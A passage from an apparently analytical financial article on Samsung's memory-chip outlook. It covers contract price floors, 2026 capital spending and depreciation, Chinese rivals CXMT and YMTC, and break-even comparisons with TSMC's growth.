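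Samsung hasn't disclosed the level of any price floors, how many contracts have one, or how much of its 2027 and 2028 output they cover. It's also unclear whether customers can postpone deliveries, or what happens to their advance payments if they stop buying. An advance payment gives a customer a reason to stay if it can't easily get the money back. A customer short of cash may still ask to renegotiate, and Samsung may prefer a lower price to losing the business.

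Some early evidence suggests that the contracts matter. When Chinese cloud companies reduced their server DRAM orders for 2027, they cut the part outside their long-term agreements, according to TrendForce. That was a mild test, since prices were still rising and other buyers wanted the chips. But TrendForce also expected terms in these agreements to make some suppliers' server DRAM prices lag behind the rising market in the fourth quarter, according to Megaobzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*.

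### New factories and Chinese competitors

Samsung plans to invest 76.8 trillion won in its chip division in 2026, 62% more than the year before, and expects to spend even more in 2027, according to Mediafax. *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증* (박, 2026) reported that Samsung had spent 52.8 trillion won of this by the end of September and that its memory lines had run at full capacity all year. That leaves 24 trillion won for the fourth quarter, well above the average of 17.6 trillion for the first three.

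The investment helps Samsung sell more memory, but it also raises costs for years, whatever happens to prices. If Samsung depreciated the 76.8 trillion won evenly over five years, depreciation would rise by about 3.8 trillion won a quarter. This is a simplification, because buildings last longer than machines. Without extra sales, a 28% fall in prices would then be enough to erase the margin lead, compared with 35% before the added depreciation.

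Samsung's rivals are expanding too. Each company has good reason to build while its factories are full, but together they can end the shortage. TrendForce expects the industry's NAND output, measured in bits, to grow by 25% to 30% in 2027, even though demand is weakening. It expects DRAM output to keep growing strongly through 2028. Samsung and SK hynix also announced plans in June to invest 800 trillion won in a new chipmaking center in southwestern South Korea, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Samsung tiếp tục lập kỷ lục lợi nhuận nhờ làn sóng AI* (2026). Because factories take a long time to build, that project matters more for prices after 2028.

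China's memory makers are most likely to affect the price of ordinary chips. Park Yu-ak, an analyst at Kiwoom, expects prices to come under pressure as Samsung competes for market share with the Chinese companies CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND. 第一财经 reported in October that CXMT was close to introducing a more compact chip layout, 4F², for high-end server memory. Micron's president said his company had studied that layout for 20 years and saw no workable way to keep shrinking it. If he is wrong, Samsung will face a new competitor in the product that has contributed most to its profits.

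### TSMC's growth

For the fourth quarter of 2026, TSMC forecast revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion and an operating margin of 56.5% to 58.5%, according to Infobae's *TSMC eleva un 68,5% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). The midpoints imply 14% more revenue than in the third quarter and an operating profit of about $30.6 billion. If TSMC grew that much and Samsung's results didn't change, memory prices would have to fall 51% to erase Samsung's revenue lead, compared with 57% without that growth.

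Samsung is still very unlikely to lose its lead that quarter. Kiwoom expected the whole company to make 111 trillion won in operating profit, and TSMC's $30.6 billion was worth about 41 trillion won at the early December exchange rate.

Over several years, TSMC could catch up even without a fall in memory prices. Market Business News reported that TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41.2% higher in dollars than a year earlier. If TSMC kept growing at that rate and the DS division's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $104 billion, TSMC would pass it around the end of 2028. Neither assumption is a forecast, and TrendForce's figures for 2027 suggest that Samsung's memory revenue will grow before then.

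The cause of a fall in memory prices will also matter. A collapse in spending on AI data centers would hurt TSMC as well, so the gap might close more slowly than the break-even calculation suggests. If new factories made memory cheaper while demand stayed strong, data center companies would have more money left for processors.

In August, TrendForce estimated that memory would take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending grew by 50% (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). That would leave about 9% less for everything else, including processors and buildings. It is hard to see how that spending could fall and still support growth like TSMC's, so either cloud companies' budgets will have to grow faster than TrendForce expected or memory will have to take a smaller share.
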